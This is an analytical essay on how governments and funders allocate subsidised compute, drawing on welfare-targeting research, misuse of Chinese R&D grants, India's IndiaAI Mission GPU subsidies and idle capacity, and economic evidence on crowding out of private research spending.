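Funders could make applying easier. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) tested the effect of doing this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. The study covered about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who probably qualified but had not enrolled. One group received a letter saying that they were likely to be eligible. Another received a similar letter and an offer of help with the application by telephone. A control group received neither. Nine months later, 6% of the control group had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and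 18% of those who were also offered help.

The extra people who enrolled were less needy. SNAP pays less to people with higher incomes, and the average monthly benefit was $146 in the control group, $115 in the letter group and $101 in the group offered help. These figures imply that people who enrolled only because they were offered help received about $80 a month. They were also healthier. So the old, harder process had kept out people with less to gain, much as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict.

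But the roughly 70% who never responded to the letters offering help by phone looked needier than those who did, with higher predicted benefits and more use of health care. Help also increased the number of very needy recipients, even though their share fell. About 21% of enrollees in the control group received the full benefit for a person living alone, compared with 15% in the group offered help. Since three times as many people enrolled in the group offered help, more than twice as many received that benefit.

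Enrolling more needy people is a clear gain for SNAP, because one person's enrolment takes nothing away from anyone else. When a compute scheme has a fixed number of machine hours, each new recipient leaves less for the others. Suppose a simpler form attracts 2,000 more applicants to the imaginary compute scheme, 200 of them needy. Equal shares fall from 1,000 hours to about 333. Twice as many needy people now get something, but their combined total falls from 200,000 hours to about 133,000.

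This suggests that compute funders should concentrate on outreach to particular places rather than on shorter forms for everyone. A visit to a small college may bring in people an easier website would miss. Allen and Taufer also worry about whether the United States' planned national AI research resource will reach researchers at institutions with fewer resources, and whether those researchers know how to use such schemes.

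### How GPU-hours differ from cash

Many computing projects have a minimum size, whereas a poor family can do something useful with almost any amount of money. If each needy applicant's project takes at least 3,000 GPU-hours, none can finish on an equal share of 1,000. The screened scheme gives each successful applicant 3,333 hours, so 160 needy projects can run. In this case, comparing 533,000 hours with 200,000 greatly understates the advantage of screening, because all of the 200,000 hours would go to projects that cannot be finished.

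A minimum size is a reason to make fewer, larger awards, but not necessarily to choose the recipients carefully. The funder could give 3,000 hours each to 333 applicants drawn at random and spend nothing on reviewers. About 67 needy projects would then finish, so screening accounts for the other 93. If the minimum were 4,000 hours, all 240 projects given 3,333 hours would fail, however well the reviewers had chosen, and the funder would have to cut the number of awards to 200.

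Giving to everyone works better when projects are small. Alderete and colleagues' study of safety filters took 109 GPU-hours in total. If every needy applicant had a project of that size, equal shares would let all 200 finish with hours to spare, while the screened scheme would let 160 finish and give each of them about thirty times the hours they could use.

Between these extremes, each extra hour may add some value to a project, but less than the hour before. Suppose each doubling of a project's hours raises its value by a fixed percentage. If only the needy applicants' projects count, equal shares do better than the screened scheme when that percentage is below about 14%. This would require returns to diminish quite steeply. If value grew with the square root of the hours, for example, each doubling would add 41%, and the screened scheme would do clearly better.

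It therefore makes sense to screen large requests more closely than small ones. For example, researchers ask the operator of Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer, directly for small grants, while the national research council evaluates large ones, according to *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (2026).

Compute also can't be saved for later, as money can. If a GPU sits idle in March, those hours are lost. A million GPU-hours is about what 114 GPUs produce running continuously for a year. Under equal shares, if the 800 applicants who aren't in need used only half of their allocations, 400,000 of those hours would be wasted unless the operator reassigned them.

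Slow reviews can also waste hours. If the machine sat idle for ten weeks while a panel met, the funder would lose 19% of the year's capacity, nearly the 20% lost to screening in the example. Operators can usually fill the gap with other jobs, but the administrative burden remains. *FAIR-Compute* identifies manual peer review, rather than a lack of hardware, as the main obstacle to expanding shared facilities.

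When a funder buys compute vouchers, every dollar spent on screening reduces the hours it can give away. But a funder that already owns a supercomputer can't pay reviewers in GPU-hours, and skipping the review wouldn't increase the machine's capacity. If the money for reviewers comes from elsewhere, the funder can screen applicants and still hand out the full million hours, of which the needy get about 667,000.

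Careful selection is worth the trouble only for a resource that is in short supply, and that resource is not always compute. JASMIN, a British facility for environmental data, runs short of storage before processing power. *FAIR-Compute* reports that JASMIN allocates computing time through a light-touch process and offers spare capacity to outside users. At DiRAC, another British facility, computing time is scarce and is allocated by peer review. Even a highly selective programme can offer its leftover hours to anyone, because an hour that would otherwise go unused costs little more than the electricity.

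The last difference is that an applicant for compute can influence the result by writing well. Officials in Peru look at a family's roof, but a panel has to infer a project's quality from a proposal. A laboratory that has won several awards knows which phrases reviewers like and how to justify a request for hours, so its proposal may score highly even if a first-time applicant has a better idea. If this bias led the reviewers to admit 40 needy applicants and 200 others, the needy would get 133,000 hours, fewer than they would get from equal shares. The reviewers might never find out, because the rejected projects wouldn't run and there would be no results to compare.

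### Do broad schemes win bigger budgets?

All of these calculations assume a fixed budget, but in politics the budget often isn't fixed. Some economists argue that narrow programmes shrink because too few voters benefit from them. *More for the Poor Is Less for the Poor* (Gelbach and Pritchett, 1997) models this argument. A policymaker decides how much of a welfare budget to reserve for people without taxable earnings and how much to share among everyone. Voters then choose the tax rate that pays for it. Poor voters always want a higher rate and rich voters want a lower one, so middle-income voters decide. They support some taxation because they might lose their jobs or because they care about the poor, but they support less when less of the money comes back to them.

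A policymaker who ignores the vote on the budget reserves as much of the money as possible for the poor. Middle-income voters respond by cutting the budget so far that the poor end up worse off than under any other division of the money. In the model, the poor do best when the policymaker doesn't target at all.

To reverse the result in the compute example, giving to everyone would have to win the funder a budget more than two and a half times as big. Screening gives the needy 533,000 hours. Under equal shares they get a fifth of the hours, so the funder would need a pool of about 2.67 million hours to give them as many.

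The evidence from welfare programmes doesn't point to an effect of that size. Gugushvili and Laenen (2021), in *Two decades after Korpi and Palme's "paradox of redistribution"*, reviewed research on the claim that countries which target welfare spending at the poor end up redistributing less. They found conflicting evidence for most steps in the argument. People in countries that rely more on means-tested benefits do tend to support redistribution less, but there is little sign that this is because the middle class sides with the rich, as the theory claims. *Does Universality Increase Budgets and Thus Reduce the Need*, an essay in a World Bank book on targeting, cites a study using European data in which more targeted systems had slightly smaller budgets but still delivered more to the poor.

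American experience fits even less well with the theory that targeted programmes wither. From 1979 to 2019, spending on the main targeted programmes grew over 40% faster a year than spending on the three main universal ones, according to Brookings' *Targeting, universalism, and other factors affecting social programs' political strength* (2022). Health care accounts for a good part of this, and spending can grow for reasons other than popularity, but the growth is still hard to reconcile with the theory. Brookings also notes that nearly all the targeted programmes that grew strongly reached well beyond the poor, often into the middle class. Those cut sharply mostly paid cash to people of working age without jobs.

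These findings fit compute only loosely. Hardly any voters will ever receive GPU-hours, so a compute scheme depends more on support from universities, firms and the politicians who represent them. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of the American research resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states over two and a half years. That gives every senator a few constituents with a reason to defend it. The pilot did this without giving equal shares to everyone who might have wanted them, so a programme can spread its awards across the country and still choose recipients carefully within each area.

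Another compromise is to give everyone a little and the needy more, which the sociologist Theda Skocpol called "targeting within universalism". In the compute example, the funder could give all 1,000 applicants 200 hours each, spend 200,000 hours' worth on screening as before, and divide the remaining 600,000 among the 240 people the reviewers admit. The needy would get 440,000 hours in total, and each of them would get at least 200. But each admitted applicant would have 2,700 hours, which is too few for a project that needs 3,000.

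## How much subsidised compute misses its intended users?

The screening example in the previous section assumed that everyone who received GPU-hours used them for the approved project. In practice, a grant can reach someone the funder never meant to help, a suitable recipient can spend it on something else, or the capacity can sit idle. Some of the best evidence on misuse comes from Chinese research grants paid in cash. India's national compute scheme provides unusually detailed figures on who gets GPUs and how many go unused.

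### Research money that paid for other things

Boeing and Peters (2024), in *The Misuse of China's R&D Subsidies*, studied 2,317 companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges between 2001 and 2011. They found that 42% of grant recipients spent grant money on something other than research, and that this money made up 53% of the total value of the grants. The grants were for research and development in general, not for compute.

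Companies don't admit to diverting research grants, so Boeing and Peters estimated the amount from published accounts. They used keywords to identify the research grants among 85,480 subsidy payments, then compared each firm's grants with its total research spending. If a firm received 10 million yuan in research grants and spent 4 million on research, at least 6 million must have gone elsewhere. The method assumes that a firm spends its grant on research before using its own money. This is reasonable because a firm risks punishment for diverting a grant but can spend its own money as it likes.

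The test is lenient in some respects, since a firm passes even if it spends the grant on a different research project from the one the government approved. A charity that gave GPU-hours for safety research would count that switch as leakage.

The test may also be too strict, since a firm that receives a grant in December may do the research the following spring. Boeing and Peters tried spreading each payment over three years, along with two other adjustments, and the share of firms that diverted money stayed between 38% and 45%. It fell to 20% when they cleared every firm whose research spending over the whole period at least matched its grants. They treat 20% as a lower bound, because a firm can divert one year's grant and still spend heavily on research in another year. They checked whether the missing money had paid for research that firms failed to record. If it had, those firms should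 have filed more patents than expected from their recorded research, but they didn't.

Firms that diverted money usually diverted nearly all of it, 96% on average. Boeing and Peters suggest this is because many research projects can't be scaled down, so a firm whose grant is too small for any worthwhile project may spend all of it on something else. Very small and very large grants were the most likely to be misused, the large ones probably because firms ran out of good ideas. Dividing compute equally could cause a similar problem if each share is too small to run a project.

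To estimate the effect of this misuse, Boeing and Peters compared growth in research spending at firms that received grants and firms that never did. They weighted the second group to match the first in size, profitability, past research and other measured traits. The grants raised research spending by less than the government paid out across all recipients, but by more than it paid out among firms that used the money as intended. On the study's logarithmic scale, the effect was 0.94 for all recipients and 2.29 for those who complied, so misuse seems to have reduced the programme's potential effect by more than half.

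The second figure is roughly the first divided by the share of firms in this part of the study that used their grants properly (0.94 / 0.41 ≈ 2.29). This calculation assumes that diverted grants added nothing to research, which a separate test supports. Better enforcement could close the gap only if the firms that diverted money had projects as good as the other firms' projects. Boeing and Peters' model gives a reason to doubt this, since firms with weaker projects have more to gain from diverting a grant. Stricter enforcement might mainly deter such firms from applying, which would save public money without adding much research.

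Firms that misused grants had more buildings and equipment, and higher sales, than similar firms without grants. But they filed no more patents and were no more productive.

The share of recipients that misused their grants fell from 81% in 2001 to 18% in 2011. Most of the fall came after 2006, when the Chinese government introduced a three-year ban from national projects, public naming and referral to prosecutors. Other changes probably helped. The share of listed firms that did any research rose from about 15% to 63% over the decade, which would leave fewer firms with a grant and no research to spend it on. Still, two results suggest that monitoring matters. Firms with mutual fund investors, which tend to monitor managers, were less likely to divert money, and firms in provinces with more corruption cases were more likely to.

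These rates probably overstate the risk of misuse for compute that a funder supplies as machine time, because a firm can't spend GPU-hours on unrelated purchases such as a new warehouse. The risk is greater when a funder reimburses cloud bills, since a firm can inflate a bill or claim for one unrelated to the project. Broad tax relief is also open to abuse. Boeing and Peters cite a study of a Chinese tax cut for research-intensive firms, which estimated that almost a quarter of the firms' reported research spending was relabelled from other expenses.

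### How India subsidises compute

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or $1.2 billion at 87 rupees to the dollar). The largest part, ₹4,563 crore, is for compute, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*.

The mission mostly subsidises GPU rental instead of buying chips. Private cloud companies bid to supply GPU time at a low price, approved users rent it from them, and the government pays part of the bill. In a March 2025 reply to the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025), the government put the average winning price at ₹115 per GPU-hour and its own contribution at 40%, which leaves the user paying ₹69, or about 80 cents.

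The Indian government's Press Information Bureau advertises "high-end" GPUs at ₹65 an hour in *Democratising AI in India* (2026). But the winning price for an H100 was about ₹140, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). A 40% subsidy reduces that to ₹84, which is still about a third of the October 2026 market rate of $2.74.

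Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the government covers the full cost of training foundation models and 40% of the cost of other work. The article relies on an unnamed source, and its figures for Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up and the first large recipient, don't obviously fit that claim. Sarvam received a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore on a bill of ₹246.71 crore, or 40%.

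The government may be covering the other 60% in exchange for a stake in the company. According to the website veda.ng, Indian press reports describe Sarvam's support as compulsorily convertible debentures, loans that must later convert into shares, which could give the government 1% to 2% of the company. This would reconcile the two subsidy rates, but the contracts aren't public. If Sarvam is worth $1 billion, the stake would be worth $10 million to $20 million, compared with a reported subsidy of about $11 million, so the government could get its money back if the company does well. But owning shares wouldn't stop the company from using its GPUs for something else, and might make the government less keen to find out.

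### Was it leakage when one firm got most of the money?

Sarvam's award accounted for 88% of the first ₹111.85 crore of compute subsidies. It helped pay for 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours, which is enough to build Olmo 3 thirteen times. On these figures alone, one company appears to have captured a broad scheme.

The timing explains much of this. Three other start-ups had also won approval to build foundation models, and Outlook Business expected each to receive a similar number of GPUs. *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, reports that the total had passed ₹1,100 crore by February 2026, and that over 85% of it supported Indian generative models from several organisations. IndiaAI's official *Number of Our Users* page has since shown a total of ₹1,326 crore. Sarvam's first award is only 7% of that,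 although the company may have received more since.

These totals count money promised, not money paid. Outlook Business and the Takshashila Institution both call it "disbursed", but the portal's term, "allocated", is more accurate. IndiaAI, which runs the mission, had received only ₹401 crore for all its activities by 9 February 2026, according to a parliamentary reply cited by veda.ng.

Whether the concentration counts as leakage depends on whom the government meant to help. One of its stated aims was to develop Indian foundation models. It received more than 500 proposals and had selected 12 by February 2026, so by that aim most of the money reached its intended users. But the mission also aims to "democratise" access to compute, and by that aim a scheme that spends over 85% of its subsidy on a few model developers mostly misses its intended users. The government can cite the large awards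 as evidence of ambition and the number of small users as evidence of fairness, without saying how much of the budget each aim should get.

Indian experts disagree about how to divide subsidised compute. In Singh's *India's AI compute race*, a Business Standard article, Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY argues for giving subsidised GPUs to "a few deserving players", because scale matters so much for frontier models. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development company at the Indian Institute of Science, would first make allocations easy to get for researchers in areas such as safety and Indian languages, then give more to start-ups that show results. Balaji's argument is strongest if the government needs a large domestic model, since a dozen half-finished training runs wouldn't produce one. It is a weaker reason to keep small users waiting when GPUs are idle.

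A separate dispute concerns how Sarvam uses its support. In November 2026 the company announced Token Factory, a service that sells access to several AI models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Critics objected because the government had chosen Sarvam to build an Indian model (Aryan, 2026, *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*). S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the electronics and IT ministry, replied that the service was separate from the subsidised work and that AI companies need revenue.

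Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, so it used at least some of the subsidised compute as intended. In NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*, Krishnan said he saw no misuse "based on what Sarvam has told us" and on people's experience, but a recipient's own account is weak evidence. Usage records from the cloud supplier could show whether any subsidised GPUs served paying customers, but not whether the subsidy freed Sarvam's own money for the new service, which is a question of crowding out.

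### Who got the other awards?

By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a news agency report on a parliamentary reply. That averages about 39,000 hours per project. Sarvam's run alone took about twice the total, so the figure evidently leaves out at least some of the foundation models. The total is also small for a scheme of this size, since the 38,231 GPUs the mission listed in March 2026 could supply it in about ten days.

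IANS's *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026) reports an earlier parliamentary statement that 78 of the first 190 projects were with government bodies, 76 with start-ups and other small firms, and 36 with academics and students. Government bodies were the largest of the six official categories, although the minister described the GPUs as a service for start-ups and academia. These bodies are eligible under the rules, so this is not strictly an inclusion error.

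Academics made up a much larger share of registered users than of approved projects. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research centre at the Indian Institute of Science, counted 194 registered users in November 2025, half of them researchers, research fellows or students. Only 19% of the projects approved by March 2026 were academic. One figure counts users and the other counts projects, and people can register without proposing a project. Still, the gap is what one would expect if academics could sign up easily but had trouble winning approval or finding the other 60% of the cost. Without GPU-hours for each category, it is also impossible to tell whether the 36 academic projects received close to 19% of the compute or far less.

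### How many of India's GPUs are idle?

Officials and journalists have published very different GPU counts for the mission, partly because they count different things. The highest figures are for GPUs that suppliers have agreed to provide. The National e-Governance Division (2025), a government agency, reported 34,333 "empanelled" GPUs in May 2025, more than three times the original target of 10,000. But by June 2025 suppliers had installed only about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. By June 2026 the official count of "onboarded" GPUs had passed 45,000.

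Veda.ng cites an Economic Times report based on a letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers. According to the report, suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs and IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, who were running 7,418, or 22% of the committed total. About four-fifths of the nearly 26,000 unused GPUs hadn't been assigned to anyone, and the rest had been assigned to users who weren't running them.

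Other published figures may be consistent with these, although they look different. In *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), the Takshashila Institution wrote that 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs were "in use". That is 38%, the same share that IndiaAI had assigned according to the letter, so the 15,114 may include assigned GPUs that users weren't running. The Centre for Society and Policy found 22,754 GPUs "allocated" on the portal in November 2025. The portal may count every award ever made, including those that have ended or that the recipient never took up.

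Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the underuse to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. If suppliers hadn't yet installed some of the committed GPUs, the 22% figure understates how well the scheme used the installed ones. Users' lack of money is a problem with the subsidy itself, because a start-up that can't pay ₹69 an hour gets nothing from a 40% discount, even if GPUs are available.

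Another cause may be that the scheme offered the wrong kind of help. A cloud consultant told Singh that more than 60% of the start-ups asking for access wanted GPUs for inference, which means running a finished model for users. Krishnan said in November 2026 that the mission had so far supported only training, and that the government was working on a scheme for inference. This doesn't quite match the earlier report that the 40% rate covered inference too. Some applicants may also have been unsure of the rules.

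### Who pays for an idle GPU?

Under the original design, the supplier bears most of the cost of idle GPUs. The government pays its share only when an approved user rents a GPU, so an unused one costs taxpayers little beyond administration. Idle GPUs are therefore more a failure to get help to people than a loss of public money. With a public supercomputer, the government pays whether or not anyone uses it.

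The suppliers asked for relief, and in October 2026 Business Standard reported that the government was likely to encourage them to sell GPU time at commercial rates to customers anywhere in the world. An official explained that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". This wouldn't be leakage if foreign customers paid the full price and the GPUs would otherwise have been idle. It could become a problem if Indian demand recovers after the suppliers have promised their best chips to foreign customers.

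The second change is more expensive. In a new bidding round for 10,000 GPUs, the government would buy five years of GPU time in advance, or 438 million GPU-hours, and give it out as people apply. The official gave example prices of ₹57 an hour for Intel's Gaudi 2 and ₹168 for AMD's MI300X. At those prices, the purchase would cost about ₹2,500 crore if all the chips were Gaudi 2s and ₹7,400 crore if all were MI300Xs. The mission's whole compute budget is ₹4,563 crore.

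Suppliers would then have a guaranteed income, which should help them attract investors, but taxpayers would pay for idle chips. If users took only 22% of the hours, each MI300X hour they used would cost the government about ₹760. For the same money, it could rent three times as many H100 hours on the open market. It would also be committed for five years to chips that will probably be outdated well before then.

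### Vouchers, resale and mining

Local governments and investors in China built many data centres quickly, and some then struggled to find customers. Chinese cities have tried to fill idle data centres by giving customers vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing power. Shenzhen announced in late 2024 that it would offer up to 500 million yuan of vouchers a year for training AI models. They cover up to half of a contract, or 60% for start-ups, with a limit of 10 million yuan per recipient. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers in July 2025.

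A cap like Shenzhen's prevents the kind of concentration seen in India, where Sarvam's first award was worth roughly 80 million yuan, eight times Shenzhen's limit. The cap also makes the subsidy less generous for large projects. A firm can get back half of a 20 million yuan contract but only a tenth of a 100 million yuan one. This suits a city that wants many customers for its data centres rather than a single very large model.

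A data centre and a customer can also abuse vouchers by signing a contract for more compute than the customer needs and sharing the subsidy. Boeing and Peters describe a similar problem with Chinese research grants, where intermediaries used political connections to help firms obtain grants and kept 20% to 50% of the money. A voucher that covers half the bill offers some protection because the customer has to pay the rest, but this doesn't help if the data centre secretly refunds that payment.

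Recipients can also misuse compute without the supplier's help. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) reported that a researcher had used NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. The researcher used more than $150,000 worth of computing time to earn between $8,000 and $10,000.

Resale is probably more tempting than mining today, because AI companies pay more for GPU time than most miners can earn from it. An approved Indian user who rents an H100 for ₹84 an hour could resell the time far below the world market price and still profit. Resale is also harder to spot than mining, since the buyer's work may look just like the approved project. But the idle GPUs are a hint that resale isn't widespread in India. If users could easily resell cheap hours, they would have applied for as many as they could get, and the scheme would already have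 run short of GPUs.

### What can monitoring catch, and what does it cost?

The simplest control is to meter usage. India's public supercomputers run software that records usage in real time, according to the National Supercomputing Mission (2025), which sets the rules for access. These records show who used a machine, when and for how long. They can reveal idle allocations and may expose cryptocurrency mining, which tends to run the same program around the clock. They can't easily distinguish a safety experiment from a commercial training run, because both may use the same software on the same kind of data. Telling them apart would require inspecting the code or the results, and a company may object to showing either.

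The supercomputing programme also limits how much a dishonest user can waste at first. Outside users who don't pay start with computing credit worth ₹100,000 (about $1,150) for six months. To get more, they must justify the request and describe what they have achieved so far, such as a published paper. But six months is a short time to produce a paper, so the rule favours quick projects over ambitious ones.

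The IndiaAI portal's rules for cloud GPUs include regular audits, extra login checks and restrictions on which internet addresses can connect. These should keep strangers out, and they make accounts harder to sell, but they do little to stop an approved user from running a friend's job.

Project approval comes earlier and takes applicants more time. The portal accepts requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes decisions on the 10th of the next, so applicants wait about two to six weeks. Requests for up to 5,000 GPU-hours can skip the committee, but only if the applicant isn't asking for a subsidy, according to the Centre for Society and Policy. At the average price, the largest subsidy on 5,000 hours is worth about $2,600, and a review by a committee of experts could easily cost a good part of that.

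So a well-funded researcher can start sooner than a poor one, whereas Nichols and Zeckhauser's ordeals are meant to favour people in greater need. The Takshashila Institution similarly argues that India's subsidy replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one, and that developers give up time to get cheap compute.

Rules against hoarding also have drawbacks. An approved Indian user must start within 30 days or lose the award, which frees GPUs for others but penalises a laboratory whose data or new engineer arrives late. The consultant Singh interviewed also complained about a seven-day limit on leases, which could interrupt a long training run. A ban on resale stops profiteering, but it also stops a laboratory that finishes early from passing its leftover hours to another. A funder could keep those hours from being wasted by letting recipients return them without harming their chances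 of another award.

A scheme with plentiful capacity can easily do too much to prevent misuse. Suppose a strict scheme and a relaxed one each have 100 GPU-hours to give out. People use 22 hours under the strict rules, all as intended, and 60 under the relaxed rules, a fifth of which are misused. The relaxed scheme still delivers 48 useful hours, more than twice as many. India's low usage has several causes, so looser rules alone might not raise it that far. But when most GPUs are idle, a misused hour seldom takes one away from an honest user, and the main cost is the subsidy paid on it. Strict checks, like careful selection, are easier to justify when every GPU is busy.

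Another option is to check what recipients produce rather than how they use the machines. The Takshashila Institution proposes vouchers that work on any cloud that meets open technical standards, on condition that recipients publish the resulting models and datasets. An official can check in a few minutes whether a model is available to download, which is much easier than working out what a GPU was used for months earlier. The condition wouldn't suit every project. A start-up may have good reasons to keep its model private, and some safety experiments produce models that nobody should release. A recipient could also publish something trivial and use most of the hours for other work, so large awards would still need someone to judge whether the results justified the compute.

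## Do compute subsidies displace private spending?

Subsidising a start-up's GPUs adds no computing if the start-up would otherwise have rented the same GPUs with its own money, even if nobody breaks a rule. Usage records can show that it ran only its approved project on them, but not whether it would have rented them without the subsidy.

Economists measure displacement by how much total research spending, public and private, rises for each dollar of subsidy. A ratio of one means the firm's own spending hasn't changed. Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on research, then gets a $200,000 grant. If its total spending rises to $1.3 million, the ratio is 1.5, and the firm has added $100,000 of its own. If the total rises only to $1.12 million, the ratio is 0.6, and the firm has cut its own spending by $80,000, which is partial crowding out. If the total stays at $1 million, the ratio is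 zero and crowding out is complete.

The answer can depend on which spending an evaluator counts. The laboratory that cancelled a purchase of 4,000 GPU-hours after receiving 10,000 free ones has a ratio of 0.6 for compute, but if it spends the savings on a research assistant, its ratio for research as a whole is one. A charity that wants more safety research might accept that, but a government that wants more computing would not.

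The strongest studies of displacement concern research and investment subsidies in general, so applying their results to compute takes some care.

### Why winners look better than they should

Firms that won subsidies usually differed from those that didn't before any money arrived, so comparing their spending doesn't isolate the subsidy's effect. Reviewers favour firms with strong research, which would probably have spent more anyway, so the comparison overstates the effect. In a programme for declining regions, it understates the effect because many recipients would have shrunk without help. Toole and colleagues (1999) surveyed 35 years of estimates and called the findings "ambivalent".

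Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, used the size of agency budgets to try to separate the effect of winning a Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) award from existing differences between winners and other firms. The SBIR programme makes large American federal agencies reserve part of their research budgets for small firms, and each agency has to spend its whole SBIR budget. A firm whose work falls under an agency with a large SBIR budget therefore has a better chance of an award, however good its research is.

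In *The R&D Boondoggle*, a shorter account of the study, Wallsten reports that each development award, worth about $500,000, reduced the firm's own research spending by about $530,000. Including the award, the firm's total research spending fell by about six cents per dollar awarded. A simple comparison linked awards to higher employment, but the link disappeared once Wallsten accounted for how agencies chose the winners.

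The $530,000 figure is imprecise because it comes from only 81 firms. Its 95% confidence interval is about $80,000 to $980,000, so the true ratio could be as high as 0.84. These were the stock-market-listed firms in a sample of 513, since only listed firms had to publish their research spending. They could probably raise money elsewhere more easily than the others, which gave them more private funding to displace. The method also assumes that firms under big-budget agencies would otherwise have behaved like the rest. This may not be true of defence contractors in the early 1990s, when military spending was falling.

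Wallsten's explanation for the result is still relevant to compute. SBIR officials had to choose proposals for technical merit and commercial potential, as a private investor might. When the Defense Department's projects reached the market less often than other agencies', government auditors asked whether it should put more emphasis on commercialisation. An official could improve the department's record by funding safer projects, including ones that needed no help. A panel that awards GPU-hours to start-ups on merit alone has the same incentive. Recipients are unlikely to correct the mistake, because firms that hope for another award have little reason to admit they didn't need the last one.

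### First grants and repeat winners

In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) studied the same programme at the Department of Energy and found a more favourable result with a stronger design. The department's officials rank the firms in each competition without knowing how many will win. On average, a competition has 11 applicants and 1.7 awards. A firm that just wins should closely resemble one that just loses, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grant.

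The first-stage grants were worth up to $150,000. Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), an early draft, found that winning one raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Howell's *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* programmes (2019), a later report to the department, found that a grant increased a firm's citation-weighted patents by about 250%, its employment by 19% and its revenue by 15%.

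None of these outcomes is research spending, so they don't give a ratio. But venture capital is private money, and a grant that nearly doubles a firm's chance of raising it probably doesn't fully crowd out private spending. Howell also doubts that winners attracted investors merely because the award advertised their quality, so the money itself seems to have mattered.

Larger follow-up grants, worth up to $1 million, did much less for each dollar. They raised patenting somewhat but had no significant effect on jobs or revenue. This comparison is weaker because too few firms competed for Howell to use the ranking method, but it probably overstates the grants' benefits. The weak results were partly due to which firms applied. Almost 40% of first-stage winners didn't seek a second grant, and a disproportionate number of these had raised venture capital, according to *Mechanisms and Impacts of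 Innovation Policy*, Howell's overview for the National Bureau of Economic Research. The rules excluded firms that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors.

Each previous award a firm had won also reduced the effect of a first-stage grant on its patents by 20%. Howell found signs that awards in both the Department of Energy's and the Air Force's versions of the programme crowd out private investment at larger firms that win many of them.

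These results favour giving compute to newcomers and scrutinising repeat winners more closely, but they don't favour tiny awards. At the October 2026 rental rate, $150,000 would buy about 55,000 GPU-hours, enough to train two models of the kind used in *Alignment Pretraining* and most of a third.

Evidence from the Air Force also suggests a risk in choosing projects by purpose. The Air Force traditionally asked for specific inventions, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft, and later added open competitions in which firms could propose anything they thought it would need. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to sell its technology to the military, raise venture capital and patent, while winning a traditional one had no measurable effect on any of these. The open competitions attracted more start-ups with little history of defence contracts, but openness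 seemed to help even among firms that entered both kinds. A compute funder could similarly choose applicants carefully without dictating exactly which experiments they run.

### What happens when every firm can claim?

Tax relief for research is the closest case to broad provision, since no panel decides whose research deserves it. But it also pays for research that firms would have done anyway. Suppose the relief is worth 15 cents for each dollar of research, and a firm that used to spend $1 million now spends $1.2 million. The government gives up $180,000 and gets $200,000 of extra research, or about $1.10 for each dollar of relief. If the firm still spends $1 million, the government gives up $150,000 and gets no extra research.

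Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022), in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, measured how firms responded to a 2008 British tax reform. Britain then gave small and medium-sized firms more generous relief than large ones, and the reform raised the asset limit for qualifying from €43 million to €86 million. The study compared firms just below and just above the new limit, using their assets in 2007, before most firms had reason to adjust them.

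From 2009 to 2011, the firms below the limit spent £63,387 more a year on research than those above it. Their average before the reform had been about £74,000. They also applied for more patents, with no sign of a fall in quality, so they probably had not just relabelled ordinary costs as research. The relief mostly expanded research at firms that already did some, and there was little evidence that it led others to start.

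Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculated from these results that each pound of lost tax produced £3.90 of research at small and medium-sized firms that deducted the relief from their profits, £2.90 at those that took it as cash because they had no profit, and £1.90 at large companies. Altogether, the relief cost £962 million a year and produced about £2.25 billion of research, a ratio of 2.3.

That is a strong result for a broad subsidy, but the large-company figure is partly an assumption because the study didn't observe how large companies responded. It assumed they responded as weakly as was statistically plausible for firms near the €86 million limit, which are much smaller than the companies that do most research. Even for these smaller firms, the estimated response was at least twice as strong as most earlier studies had found. It was concentrated in industries where firms were short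 of cash, and the reform took effect during a financial crisis.

The ratio also leaves out benefits to other firms. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that, in fields with up to about 200 patenting firms, companies patented more when another firm with similar technology qualified for the more generous tax relief. They couldn't detect this effect in larger fields, where one firm's research is too small a part of the total. Machine learning is a very large field, so a similar study would probably miss any spillovers from an ordinary start-up's compute.

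British R&D tax relief has covered cloud computing only since 2023, so the study's firms were claiming mainly for staff and materials. Spending on compute might respond more strongly to a subsidy, since a firm can rent more GPUs much faster than it can hire another scientist. But the same cloud account may also run the company's website and serve its customers, so the firm could easily claim ordinary costs as research.

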